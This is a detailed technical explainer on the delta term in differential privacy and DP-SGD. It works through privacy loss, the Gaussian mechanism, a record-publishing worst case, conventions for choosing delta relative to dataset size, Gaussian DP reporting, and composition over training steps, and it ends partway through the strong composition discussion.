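# The delta term in differentially private deep learning: how it is counted over training, and when it fails on large datasets

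## What delta adds to a privacy guarantee, and how private training works

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on an algorithm that handles personal data. It limits how far any one record can shift the probabilities of the algorithm's outputs, so that someone who sees an output learns little about whether that record was in the data. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for statistical databases. In machine learning, the output is a trained model, a long list of weights. Privacy is a practical concern here because researchers have extracted exact copies of training data from production language models using only query access, as Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) recount in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*.

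The standard remedy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which adds random noise at every step of training. Its privacy guarantee has two parameters, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ). Epsilon gets most of the attention. Delta is usually a small number such as 10⁻⁵, but how much harm it permits depends on the number of records in the dataset.

### Neighbouring datasets and pure differential privacy

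Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record, but the definition of "differ" varies between papers. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), which made DP-SGD practical for neural networks, adds or removes a record. Pillutla and colleagues by default replace one record with another. A third convention, zero-out, replaces a record with a blank one whose gradient is zero. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) uses zero-out only for its proof and does not change the training.

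The same ε is roughly twice as strong a guarantee under replacement as under the other two conventions. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sum of values between −1 and 1. Adding or removing a value changes the sum by at most 1, while replacing a −1 with a +1 changes it by 2. A "record" can also mean either one training example or everything a single user contributed, and a guarantee for examples is much weaker than one for users.

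An algorithm M satisfies pure ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Suppose a dataset holds one person's answer to a yes-or-no question, and its neighbour holds the opposite answer. The algorithm prints the true answer with probability 2/3 and the false one with probability 1/3, a method survey researchers call randomised response. A printed "yes" is twice as likely when the true answer is yes as when it is no, so e^ε = 2 and ε = ln 2, about 0.69. An observer who started with even odds would then favour the printed answer two to one.

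### The additive term

Pure differential privacy must hold for every output, however rare, so it can require a lot of noise. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, analyzes the release of many counts, each with its own Laplace noise. In his worst case, the ratio reaches its maximum only when every noise draw is positive. With twenty counts, that happens less than once in a million releases, but it still determines ε for the whole release.

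The relaxed version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small constant to the right-hand side:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Now change the survey algorithm a little. One time in a hundred it prints the true answer with a stamp reading "certain". The other ninety-nine times it behaves as before. (These figures follow from the inequality alone and describe no published system.)

| Output | Probability if the truth is yes | Probability if the truth is no |
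|---|---|---|
| yes, certain | 0.01 | 0 |
| yes | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| no | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| no, certain | 0 | 0.01 |

Without δ, no finite ε covers the first row, since no multiple of zero reaches 0.01. With ε = ln 2 and δ = 0.01, the inequality holds. It is tightest for the set containing both kinds of yes, where the left side is 0.67 and the right side is 2 × 0.33 + 0.01 = 0.67.

### Privacy loss, and why delta is not the probability of failure

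The privacy loss at an output y is the logarithm of how much likelier y is on one dataset than on its neighbour:

loss(y) = ln( Pr[M(D) = y] / Pr[M(D′) = y] ).

The loss is random because the output is random. Y denotes the loss when the algorithm runs on D. In the table, if the truth is yes, Y is infinite with probability 0.01, ln 2 with probability 0.66 and −ln 2 with probability 0.33. A large positive value is strong evidence for the true dataset, while a negative value is evidence for the wrong one.

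Pure ε-differential privacy means that Y never exceeds ε. If Pr[Y > ε] ≤ δ for every pair of neighbours, the algorithm is (ε, δ)-private, but an (ε, δ)-private algorithm can have Pr[Y > ε] greater than δ for some pairs. Many good sources nevertheless describe (ε, δ)-differential privacy as meaning that Y exceeds ε with probability at most δ. Abadi and colleagues write that δ allows for plain ε-privacy to be "broken with probability δ". *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* (Canonne, 2021) equates the two conditions in the main text and corrects this in a footnote.

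Removing the stamp from the survey algorithm shows this. A certain yes and an ordinary yes now look the same, so the algorithm outputs "yes" with probability 0.67 if the truth is yes and 0.33 if it is no. The ratio is 2.03, so the loss is 0.708, slightly above ε = ln 2 (0.693). The chance that the loss exceeds ε rises from 1% to 67%, although the observer has strictly less information than before. Delta is still 0.67 − 2 × 0.33 = 0.01.

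The field settled on the additive definition in large part because the (ε, δ) guarantee survives any processing of the output that does not go back to the data. Machanavajjhala and colleagues had proposed bounding Pr[Y > ε] directly, under the name probabilistic differential privacy. But *Information Leakage Envelopes* (Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2026) explains that an algorithm can meet that condition and then no longer meet it once someone processes its output.

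The exact relation between delta and the loss is

δ(ε) = E[(1 − e^(ε−Y))₊],

where E is the average over runs of the algorithm and the subscript plus sign turns negative values into zero. This gives the smallest delta for one pair of neighbours, and the guarantee has to cover the worst pair. As ε varies, the result traces out the algorithm's privacy curve. Every point on the curve is a valid guarantee for the same algorithm, so a published (ε, δ) is one point that somebody picked.

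Steinke gives a short proof of the formula, as does *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (Canonne, Kamath and Steinke, 2020). Delta must be at least the largest possible value of Pr[M(D) ∈ S] − e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. That difference is largest when S contains exactly the outputs whose loss exceeds ε, since any other output would add zero or less. Each output y in S then contributes Pr[M(D) = y] × (1 − e^(ε−loss(y))), and summing these contributions gives the average in the formula.

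Every output whose privacy loss exceeds ε counts towards delta, with a weight that depends on the size of the excess. An infinite loss has weight 1, and a loss of ε + 1 has weight 0.63. In the unstamped survey, the excess and the weight are both about 0.015, so a 67% chance of exceeding ε gives a delta of only 0.01. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) gives an equivalent form, in which delta is the probability that the loss exceeds ε by at least a random margin drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1.

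It follows that the smallest valid delta is a lower bound on the chance of exceeding ε, and Saeidian and colleagues call the popular reading misleading for this reason. Delta does control that chance at a higher threshold. They cite the bound

Pr[Y > 2ε] ≤ δ / (1 − e^(−ε)).

At ε = 1 the right-hand side is about 1.6δ, which is nearly as good as the popular reading, but at twice the epsilon. At ε = 0.1 it is about 10.5δ. Delta is also an upper bound on the probability of an infinite loss, as in the outright disclosure that the stamp produced. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) adds that most mechanisms in practical use cannot have an infinite loss.

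The probabilistic quantity is still sometimes called δ. *Provable Mixing Properties of Parallel Mixnets Revisited* (Ingo, Druschel and Garg, 2026) studies networks that shuffle messages to hide who sent them. Its δ is the chance, over runs of the network, that an eavesdropper's odds on two messages differ by more than a factor of e^ε. This is a good guarantee, but its δ isn't directly comparable to the one in DP-SGD because they measure different things.

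### The Gaussian mechanism

DP-SGD gets its privacy from Gaussian noise. Suppose an analyst wants to publish a vector f(D) computed from a dataset D. The sensitivity of f is the largest Euclidean distance between its values on two neighbouring datasets. The Gaussian mechanism adds independent normal noise to each coordinate of f(D), with a standard deviation of σ times the sensitivity, and publishes the result. The mechanism's privacy depends only on σ, which is called the noise multiplier.

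To see why, take a single number with sensitivity 1, and suppose that f is 1 on D and 0 on D′. Dividing one bell curve by the other and taking the logarithm leaves a loss of (2y − 1)/(2σ²) at output y. This is a straight line in y, so when y is normal the loss is normal too, with mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ². Putting that into the formula for delta gives the curve that Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, derived:

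δ(ε) = Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The first term is the chance that the loss exceeds ε. The second is the correction that the popular reading leaves out.

Evaluating both for a single release with σ = 4 gives the following (again a direct calculation from the formula, with no sampling of records):

| ε | δ(ε) | Chance that the loss exceeds ε |
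|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.0027 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.5 | 8.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

At ε = 1 in the table, the chance of exceeding ε is eighteen times delta. For a dataset of 60,000 records, 1/n is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than delta but smaller than the chance of exceeding ε.

In the top row, the loss exceeds zero more than half the time, however much noise the analyst adds. Bounding Pr[Y > ε] can therefore never prove a delta below one half at ε = 0, even though the true delta shrinks as the noise grows. Balle and Wang used this case to show that the textbook formula adds more noise than necessary. In their experiments, calibrating the noise to the exact curve reduced its variance by at least a third.

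This mechanism cannot satisfy pure ε-differential privacy because its privacy loss has no upper limit, but the loss is always finite and very large values are extremely rare. In the table, raising ε from 1 to 1.5 cuts delta by a factor of about 36,000. Ponomareva and colleagues call this kind of failure "graceful", as opposed to "catastrophic" failure, where an algorithm reveals records in the clear. The (ε, δ) inequality alone does not distinguish between them, so an algorithm whose one bad outcome is full disclosure can have exactly the same ε and δ as a Gaussian mechanism.

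### DP-SGD, line by line

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent trains a network in many small steps. At each step, it picks a batch of examples, computes the gradient for each one (the direction in which to move the weights to reduce the error on that example), and moves the weights slightly along the average gradient. Abadi and colleagues add noise at each step, where they can directly control the influence of each record. They rejected adding noise to the finished weights because nobody has a useful, tight estimate of how much one record can affect those weights, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model.

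Starting from random weights, each of the T steps goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch. Each of the n records enters independently with probability q = L/n, the sampling rate, where L is the intended batch size. The actual size varies from step to step.
2. Compute the gradient for every record in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C. With C = 4, a gradient of length 12 shrinks to a third of its size, and one of length 3 passes unchanged.
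4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add normal noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, then divide by L.
6. Move the weights against the result, by an amount that the learning rate sets.

The privacy proof depends on clipping because a single record's unclipped gradient could be any size, leaving the sum with no finite sensitivity. Clipping ensures that adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C, so steps 4 and 5 are a Gaussian mechanism with noise multiplier σ. Replacing a record can change the sum by up to 2C, in which case the same noise amounts to a multiplier of only σ/2. Step 6 causes no further privacy loss because it uses only the noisy sum.

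Random sampling also helps. In their experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, Abadi and colleagues used L = 600, so q = 0.01 and any given image is left out of about 99% of the steps. An epoch is 1/q steps, here 100, which process n examples on average. Training for 100 epochs takes T = 10,000 steps, and each image is used in about 100 of them.

With C = 4 and σ = 4, one of the noise levels they tried, the noise on each coordinate of the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of 16/600, or about 0.027. One image can move that average by at most 4/600, or about 0.007, but 600 images whose gradients point in the same direction can move it by as much as 4, so the network can still learn. They clipped each layer of the network separately, but this example uses a single limit to keep the arithmetic simple.

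The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the training procedure, has the model's weights and controls every record in the dataset except the one being protected. It depends on the batches being drawn as in step 1. Abadi and colleagues assumed this in their analysis, but noted that in practice people shuffle the data and divide it into groups.

A procedure called an accountant converts σ, q and T into a total (ε, δ) for the whole run.

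### Three additive quantities

Three different small numbers turn up in this accounting, all of them additive and all of them on the delta side.

The first is the δ in the definition, stated for the whole training run. Abadi and colleagues say it should preferably be smaller than 1/n, because in the worst case an algorithm can expose nδ records on average.

The second is the sum of the small deltas given to each training step, which is the simplest way to account for many steps. If each of 10,000 steps has a delta of 10⁻⁹, the whole run has a delta of 10⁻⁵, and the guarantee for the people in the data depends only on that total.

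The third comes from numerical error. Programs that compute a privacy curve numerically have to truncate and round the distribution of the privacy loss, so the delta they return can be off by some amount, which Gopi and colleagues call δ_error. This error is unrelated to the noise added in training. They require δ_error to be far smaller than δ, which in turn has to be far smaller than 1/n. In their case study on DP-SGD, they set δ to 10⁻⁷ and δ_error to 10⁻¹⁰.

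Each of the three has to stand comparison with 1/n. Multiplying by n makes the comparison easy to read, since anything near or above 1 is a warning:

| Quantity | Value | Times 60,000 records | Times a billion records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta stated for the run | 10⁻⁷ | 0.006 | 100 |
| Sum of 10,000 per-step deltas of 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 | 10,000 |
| Numerical error of the accountant | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000006 | 0.1 |

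## An algorithm that meets the definition and still publishes records

The advice to keep δ below 1/n comes from a worst case in which an algorithm publishes each record unaltered with probability δ, independently of the others. Nobody would call this algorithm private, yet it is (0, δ)-differentially private, and ε = 0 is the strictest possible value.

To prove this, suppose that Ann's record is in D, and that D′ is the same dataset without it. The output is an unordered list, so a withheld record leaves no gap. When Ann's coin lands tails, which happens with probability 1 − δ, the output on D has the same distribution as the output on D′. So for any set S of outputs,

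Pr[M(D) ∈ S] = (1 − δ) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ · Pr[M(D) ∈ S, given heads for Ann].

The last probability is at most 1, so the left side is at most Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ, which is the definition with ε = 0. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. Dropping the last term gives Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≥ (1 − δ) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], so Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] exceeds Pr[M(D) ∈ S] by at most δ. If the neighbouring dataset has Bob's record in place of Ann's, the same argument works if one coin is used for both records.

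For this algorithm, a larger ε does not allow a smaller δ. Let S be the set of outputs that include Ann's record, and assume that nobody else has an identical record. S has probability δ on D and zero on D′, and multiplying zero by e^ε still gives zero, so the algorithm's privacy curve is flat at δ.

No algorithm with the same δ can expose more people on average in this way. *Differential Privacy* (2014), which proposes an economic method for choosing ε, considers an output that reveals someone's data and could never occur without that person. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, such an output has probability at most δ, whatever ε is. The expected number of people exposed out of n is therefore at most nδ, and the coin-tossing algorithm reaches this limit.

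### One person's risk and everyone's

The chance that the algorithm publishes at least one record is 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, or very nearly 1 − e^(−nδ). With δ = 10⁻⁵, the arithmetic gives:

| Records (n) | Expected number published (nδ) | Chance of publishing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | practically 100% |

In the last row the number published has a standard deviation of about 100, so it will almost always fall between 9,700 and 10,300.

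Ann's own risk is one in 100,000 in every row, because the definition does not include n. That is the relevant figure when she decides whether to hand over her data, and she may well accept it. But the company that holds a billion records will publish about 10,000 people's data every time it runs the algorithm.

The average number of disclosures, nδ, also doesn't determine how they are spread across runs. Canonne's version of the algorithm in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* picks exactly δn records at random and prints them. *On the Generalization Properties of Differential Privacy* (2015) uses one that outputs the whole database with probability δ and an empty one otherwise. Both are (0, δ)-private. With a million records and δ = 10⁻⁵, both expose ten people per run on average, but Canonne's algorithm exposes exactly ten every time, while the other exposes all million in about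 one run out of 100,000 and nobody in the rest.

Some real data releases work this way. A statistical office that publishes a random 1% of its census returns unaltered is running the coin-tossing algorithm with δ = 0.01. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) states that catastrophic failure arises whenever a mechanism releases some outputs exactly, even if it chooses them at random.

### Rules for choosing delta

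Abadi and colleagues' rule, δ below 1/n, still allows values at which the coin-tossing algorithm will probably publish a record. At δ = 1/n, the algorithm publishes one record on average and at least one with probability 63%. Canonne therefore recommends a δ far below 1/n. To keep the chance of any disclosure under 1%, nδ can be at most about 0.01, which for a billion records means a δ of 10⁻¹¹.

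Other rules name a specific function of n. OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys*, a page in a public registry of differential privacy deployments, gives a rule of thumb that δ should be at most 1/n². It also describes typical values as around 10⁻⁵ or smaller, but 10⁻⁵ satisfies the 1/n² rule only for datasets of up to 316 records. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) lists two conventions: 1/n^c with c greater than 1, credited to Ponomareva and colleagues, and a "cryptographically small" δ, credited to Vadhan (2017).

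For the cryptographic standard, theorists often require δ to be negligible in n, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every fixed c. An example is n^(−ln n), which is about 3 × 10⁻⁵³ for 60,000 records. Negligibility describes how δ behaves as n grows, so nobody can check it for a single dataset.

Practitioners disagree too. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *We Need a Standard*, interviewed 12 differential privacy experts and asked about normal values. One answered 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, another 1/(n log n), and a third 1/√n. The table shows how many records the coin-tossing algorithm would publish on average under each rule, taking δ at the largest value that the rule allows and using natural logarithms:

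| Rule | 60,000 records | 1 billion records |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 1/√n | 245 | 31,600 |
| δ = 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 | 10,000 |
| δ = 1/n | 1 | 1 |
| δ = 1/(n log n) | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| δ = 1/n² | 0.00002 | 0.000000001 |

The 1/√n rule is hard to defend for a dataset of any size. It makes δ smaller as the dataset grows, but so slowly that the number of exposed people keeps rising. A fixed δ of 10⁻⁵ is tolerable for tens of thousands of records, but on its own it does not protect against mass disclosure in a dataset of a billion.

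With Gaussian noise, a much stricter δ requires only moderately more noise. Gomez and colleagues' conversion table implies that cutting δ by a factor of 10,000, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, takes about 50% more noise at ε = 1 and about a third more at ε = 8. Any extra noise in training still reduces accuracy somewhat.

Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives different advice on δ depending on how the privacy guarantee was proved. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Near and Darais (2023) warn that an algorithm can release one random person's data and still qualify once δ exceeds 1/n. (The inequality already holds at δ = 1/n, when one record replaces another.) They recommend avoiding (ε, δ)-differential privacy where possible, and otherwise setting δ very small compared with n. But where an analyst has proved a guarantee under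 a different definition and converts it to (ε, δ) only for reporting, they call 10⁻⁵ reasonable in most cases, without reference to n. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) replaced the draft with a final version in March 2025.

The draft's reason is that the definitions it prefers, including Rényi and Gaussian differential privacy, rule out catastrophic failure, so the analyst's choice of δ only selects a point on the privacy curve. In one of its examples, the same guarantee converts to ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and to ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰.

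### Gaussian noise fails gradually

Canonne gives the usual reply that private algorithms in real use do not behave like the record-publishing algorithm. The Census Bureau analysis *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* likewise says that interpreting δ as the probability of catastrophic failure is irrelevant for most mechanisms.

For the Gaussian mechanism the reply is right, and the difference is enormous. Take one with μ = 0.254, where μ is the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise, or 1/σ. From the formula for its privacy curve, ε is about 0.94 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The coin-tossing algorithm with δ = 10⁻⁵ also satisfies (0.94, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy, because a guarantee at ε = 0 holds at every larger ε. Here is how often the privacy loss exceeds various levels under each of them, calculated from a normal distribution with mean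 μ²/2 and standard deviation μ in the Gaussian case:

| Privacy loss above | Coin-tossing algorithm | Gaussian mechanism, μ = 0.254 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸⁵ |
| any finite level | 10⁻⁵ | 0 |

The Gaussian mechanism's privacy loss exceeds 0.94 about eighteen times as often as the coin-tossing algorithm's does, but almost always by very little. A loss of 2 would move an observer from even odds to 88% confidence. With a billion records, the expected number of people with a loss above 2 is 10,000 under the coin-tossing algorithm and about 0.000005 under the Gaussian mechanism.

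The Gaussian mechanism also reaches δ = 10⁻⁹ at an ε of about 1.42, whereas the coin-tossing algorithm's δ stays at 10⁻⁵ however large ε becomes.

Simulations suggest that the remaining failures are even rarer. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who knows every participant but one and updates a belief about whether a given person is in the data. The paper derives limits on how much that belief can change and a ceiling on how often the Gaussian mechanism breaks those limits. In the paper's simulations, the mechanism broke them several orders of magnitude less often than the ceiling allows.

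However, Canonne's claim is too broad for differential privacy as a whole. The NIST draft itself describes a useful technique that can fail catastrophically. It takes the categories of a histogram from the data, as database software does for a "GROUP BY" query. Suppose a company publishes counts of search queries. A query that only one person typed can appear in the output only if that person is in the data. The usual fix is to add noise to every count and drop the counts that fall below a threshold. Occasionally the noise lifts a count of one over the threshold, and the software publishes that person's query word for word. Here δ has to cover the chance of an actual disclosure, so the comparison with 1/n fully applies. If a billion people had each typed one unique query, and each query had a 10⁻⁵ chance of being published, about 10,000 queries would be published.

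DP-SGD with correctly sampled batches behaves like the Gaussian mechanism here, but someone who knows only the pair (0.94, 10⁻⁵) can't rule out worse behavior. By the general inequality that Sørensen and colleagues use, a finer version of the 2ε bound, any algorithm with that pair has a privacy loss above 2 with probability at most δ/(1 − e^(ε−2)), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is three billion times the Gaussian figure.

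Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, consider what someone can conclude from ε and δ alone. In their example, employees answer whether they feel supported by their manager, and the manager receives noisy totals. The employees know that the release satisfies ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷ but not how the noise works. The manager starts out 50% sure that a certain employee answered no. Under pure differential privacy with the same ε, the manager's final belief would always lie between 48% and 52%. With the added δ, Kazan and colleagues can guarantee this range only with probability 99%, although δ might seem to allow an exception only once in ten million times.

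### Reporting one Gaussian parameter

Gomez and colleagues propose to replace the pair with a single number, μ. They start from a membership inference attack, in which the attacker looks at the trained model and decides whether a particular record was in the training data. The attack has a false positive rate, the share of non-members it wrongly flags, and a true positive rate, the share of members it catches. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP) if no attack does better than the best test for telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution centred at 0 or one centred at μ, both with standard deviation 1. At a false positive rate of α, the true positive rate is then at most

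Φ(μ − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For μ = 0.254 and α = 10%, this comes to 15%, not much better than guessing.

Their main example is a DP-SGD run by De and colleagues (2022) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 50,000 training examples. The run used σ = 9.4, a sampling rate of about 0.33 and 2,000 steps, with a reported accuracy of 81.4% at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. An exact calculation shows that an attack with a 10% false positive rate can identify at most 61% of members. The best limit available from ε and δ alone is 99.95%, because they guarantee only that the miss rate is at least about 0.9 · e^(−ε), which is a few hundredths of a percent when ε is near 8.

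A second complaint is that ε values are comparable only at the same δ, but authors who follow the usual rules choose δ based on the size of their dataset. In the conversion table, a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ has μ = 1.26, while one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ = 1.31, so the mechanism with the larger ε is more private.

Gomez and colleagues use a numerical accountant to compute the exact trade-off between the two kinds of error, then report the smallest μ whose curve is a valid guarantee at every false positive rate. (Earlier work estimated μ from a central-limit approximation, which can make training look more private than it is.) They measure the fit by "regret", roughly the shift in both error rates needed to close the gap between the exact curve and the reported one. A regret below 0.01 means that μ overstates the attacker's best advantage, the true positive rate minus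 the false positive rate, by at most two percentage points.

For the CIFAR-10 run, they find μ = 1.57 with a regret of about 0.001. Reporting the (ε, δ) pair instead gives a regret of 0.217. The paper's table of De and colleagues' results lists μ = 1.3 for the same run, so there is an error somewhere in the paper. The 61% figure agrees with 1.57, whereas 1.3 would give 51%.

Gomez and colleagues tried different noise levels, sampling rates and numbers of steps, and found as a rule of thumb that regret stays below 0.01 when σ is at least 2 and there are at least 400 steps. They assume Poisson sampling and neighbours that differ by adding or removing a record. The MNIST settings from Abadi and colleagues' experiment, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, are well above both minimums. More steps or more noise improve the fit, while the sampling rate has no simple effect.

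The fit is worse for randomised response. The survey algorithm with ε = ln 2, which gives the true answer two times in three, has μ = 0.86 by their formula. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best attack on it has a true positive rate of 2%, but μ = 0.86 allows for 7%. Both percentages follow from the definitions. The reported guarantee is valid but understates the algorithm's privacy. Gomez and colleagues also leave open how to characterise several other techniques, including some that first test whether it is safe to release statistics about a dataset.

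The record-publishing algorithm does not satisfy μ-GDP for any finite μ. An attacker who flags only people whose records appear in the clear never flags a non-member and catches each member with probability δ. Under μ-GDP, an attack with no false positives cannot catch anyone, however large μ is. More generally, Gomez and colleagues prove that a single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero is never enough to derive a finite μ. This is arguably the proposal's best feature, though it looks like a limitation, because anyone who publishes a valid μ has ruled out the record-publishing algorithm.

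Analysts who have used zero-concentrated differential privacy, a relative of Rényi differential privacy with a single parameter ρ, can now convert their results to Gaussian differential privacy. Chen, Pandey and Awan (2026), in *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy*, prove that every such guarantee implies a μ of at most √(8ρ). For ρ = 0.1, their exact formula gives a μ of about 0.56. A Gaussian mechanism with the same ρ has a μ of 0.45, so the conversion overstates μ for that mechanism, but converting from μ to ρ and back at most doubles μ.

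The size of the dataset still matters when a single μ describes the privacy guarantee. For a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1.57, as in the CIFAR-10 example, the chance of a privacy loss above 10, which multiplies an observer's odds by more than 22,000, is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. If every record is as exposed as the worst case, the expected number of such losses is 0.0006 among 50,000 records and about 12 among a billion. This is still far better than publishing 10,000 records outright, but "graceful" failure at a weak privacy level can leave a few people badly exposed in a very large dataset. Regret can't be used to judge this risk, because a shift of 0.001 is far larger than a probability of one in a billion. However, μ is an upper bound over the whole curve, so any error overstates the risk.

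### What experts want on a privacy label

The case against reporting only ε and δ is weaker when authors also publish their training settings, since anyone with σ, q and T can compute the whole curve of ε against δ. Many deployments do not disclose all of these settings. Dibia and colleagues held their 2024 interviews to find out what a standard privacy label, modelled on food nutrition labels, should contain.

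All the experts wanted the privacy parameters on it, including ε, δ and alternatives such as ρ. Eight stressed the unit of privacy, which is whether the guarantee covers a single record, a day of activity or everything about a person, and seven thought people often overlook it. Some also asked for the type of algorithm, settings such as clipping limits and noise multipliers, and the deployment model, which determines who can see the raw data. Others wanted accuracy figures, results of actual attacks, or the guarantee expressed as an attacker's error rates. One expert wanted the algorithm named because ε and δ may not be equally tight for every mechanism, which is the problem with the coin-tossing algorithm.

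Only three experts rated the importance of δ for different audiences. All three considered it very important for technical readers, and one thought it somewhat important for the public. That expert wanted δ disclosed partly to stop organisations from hiding what they do. Another saw little need to show it to the public if everyone agrees on a very small value, and felt that there was already more consensus about δ. But the experts suggested very different values in the interviews. For a billion records, the largest, 1/√n, is about 650,000 times the smallest, 1/(n log n).

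## Adding up delta over 10,000 training steps

The MNIST run of Abadi and colleagues adds noise to a sum at each of 10,000 steps, and the final weights depend on all of these noisy sums. Before their paper, researchers accounted for such a run by finding an (ε, δ) pair for each step and using a composition theorem to combine the pairs into one for the whole run. With a seemingly reasonable delta of 10⁻⁵ for each noisy sum, this method gives a total delta of 10⁻³, so nδ = 60 for 60,000 records.

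The run still uses q = 0.01, σ = 4 and T = 10,000. The totals below are calculated directly from the formulas unless a source is credited.

### The pair for one step

The privacy guarantee of Gaussian noise is a curve of (ε, δ) pairs, but applying a composition theorem requires choosing one pair, (ε₀, δ₀). With σ = 4 and δ₀ = 10⁻⁵, ε₀ is 0.93.

That pair describes the risk to a record that is certainly in the batch. Any given record is in only 1% of the batches, and this reduces both numbers. Suppose Ann's record is in D but not in D′. With probability 1 − q she misses the batch, and the output has the same distribution as on D′. With probability q she is in it, and then the chance of any set S of outputs is at most e^ε₀ times its chance on D′, plus δ₀. Averaging over the two cases gives

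Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ (1 − q + q·e^ε₀) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + q·δ₀.

So the sampled step has ε₁ = ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)) and δ₁ = qδ₀. Steinke also proves the inequality with D and D′ swapped, and gives an example in which the formula for ε₁ is exact. When ε₀ is small, ε₁ is close to qε₀, so people often say that sampling turns (ε, δ) into (qε, qδ). Here δ₁ is 10⁻⁷ and ε₁ is 0.0151, noticeably more than qε₀ = 0.0093 because ε₀ = 0.93 isn't very small.

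The argument assumes that Ann's presence in the batch is independent of everyone else's and that the attacker does not know who was in it. Steinke mentions a sampler that takes the entire dataset with probability q and nobody otherwise. Each person is still included with probability q, but privacy does not meaningfully improve, since the output may well reveal whether the dataset was used.

### Basic composition

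If each of T steps is (ε, δ)-private, the whole run is (Tε, Tδ)-private. For pure differential privacy, where δ = 0, this holds because the probability of a sequence of independent outputs is the product of their individual probabilities. The ratio of each output's probabilities on two neighboring datasets is at most e^ε, so the ratio for the whole sequence is at most e^(Tε).

An (ε, δ)-private step can have a privacy loss above ε with probability greater than δ, so Steinke's proof splits each step's output distribution into two parts. With probability 1 − δ the output comes from a part that satisfies pure ε-differential privacy, and with probability δ it comes from a part with no restrictions. The chance that at least one of the T steps draws its output from the unrestricted part is 1 − (1 − δ)^T, which is at most Tδ. If none does, the privacy losses add up to at most Tε.

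The theorem also covers training, where each gradient depends on the weights from earlier steps, because it only requires that each step meet its guarantee whatever the earlier outputs were.

For the MNIST run, basic composition gives ε = 151 and δ = 10⁻³. This ε would allow the odds to change by a factor of about 10⁶⁵, so the result is no meaningful privacy guarantee.

### Strong composition

Basic composition assumes that every step's loss points the same way, as strongly as it can. In 2010 Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, proved a much better bound by allowing a little extra delta, δ′. The run is (ε′, Tδ + δ′)-private, where

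ε′ = ε√(2T ln(1/δ′)) + Tε(e^ε − 1).

The proof sets aside the unrestricted parts as before, which adds Tδ to the total delta. In the rest of each step, the loss lies between −ε and ε, and its average is far smaller than ε. In the worst case, a step behaves like randomised response, where the loss is ε with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), slightly more than half, and −ε otherwise. The average is then about ε²/2. Losses from different steps mostly cancel, so the total behaves like a random walk with a slight upward drift. The random part of the walk exceeds the first term of the formula with probability at most δ′, and the second term bounds the drift.

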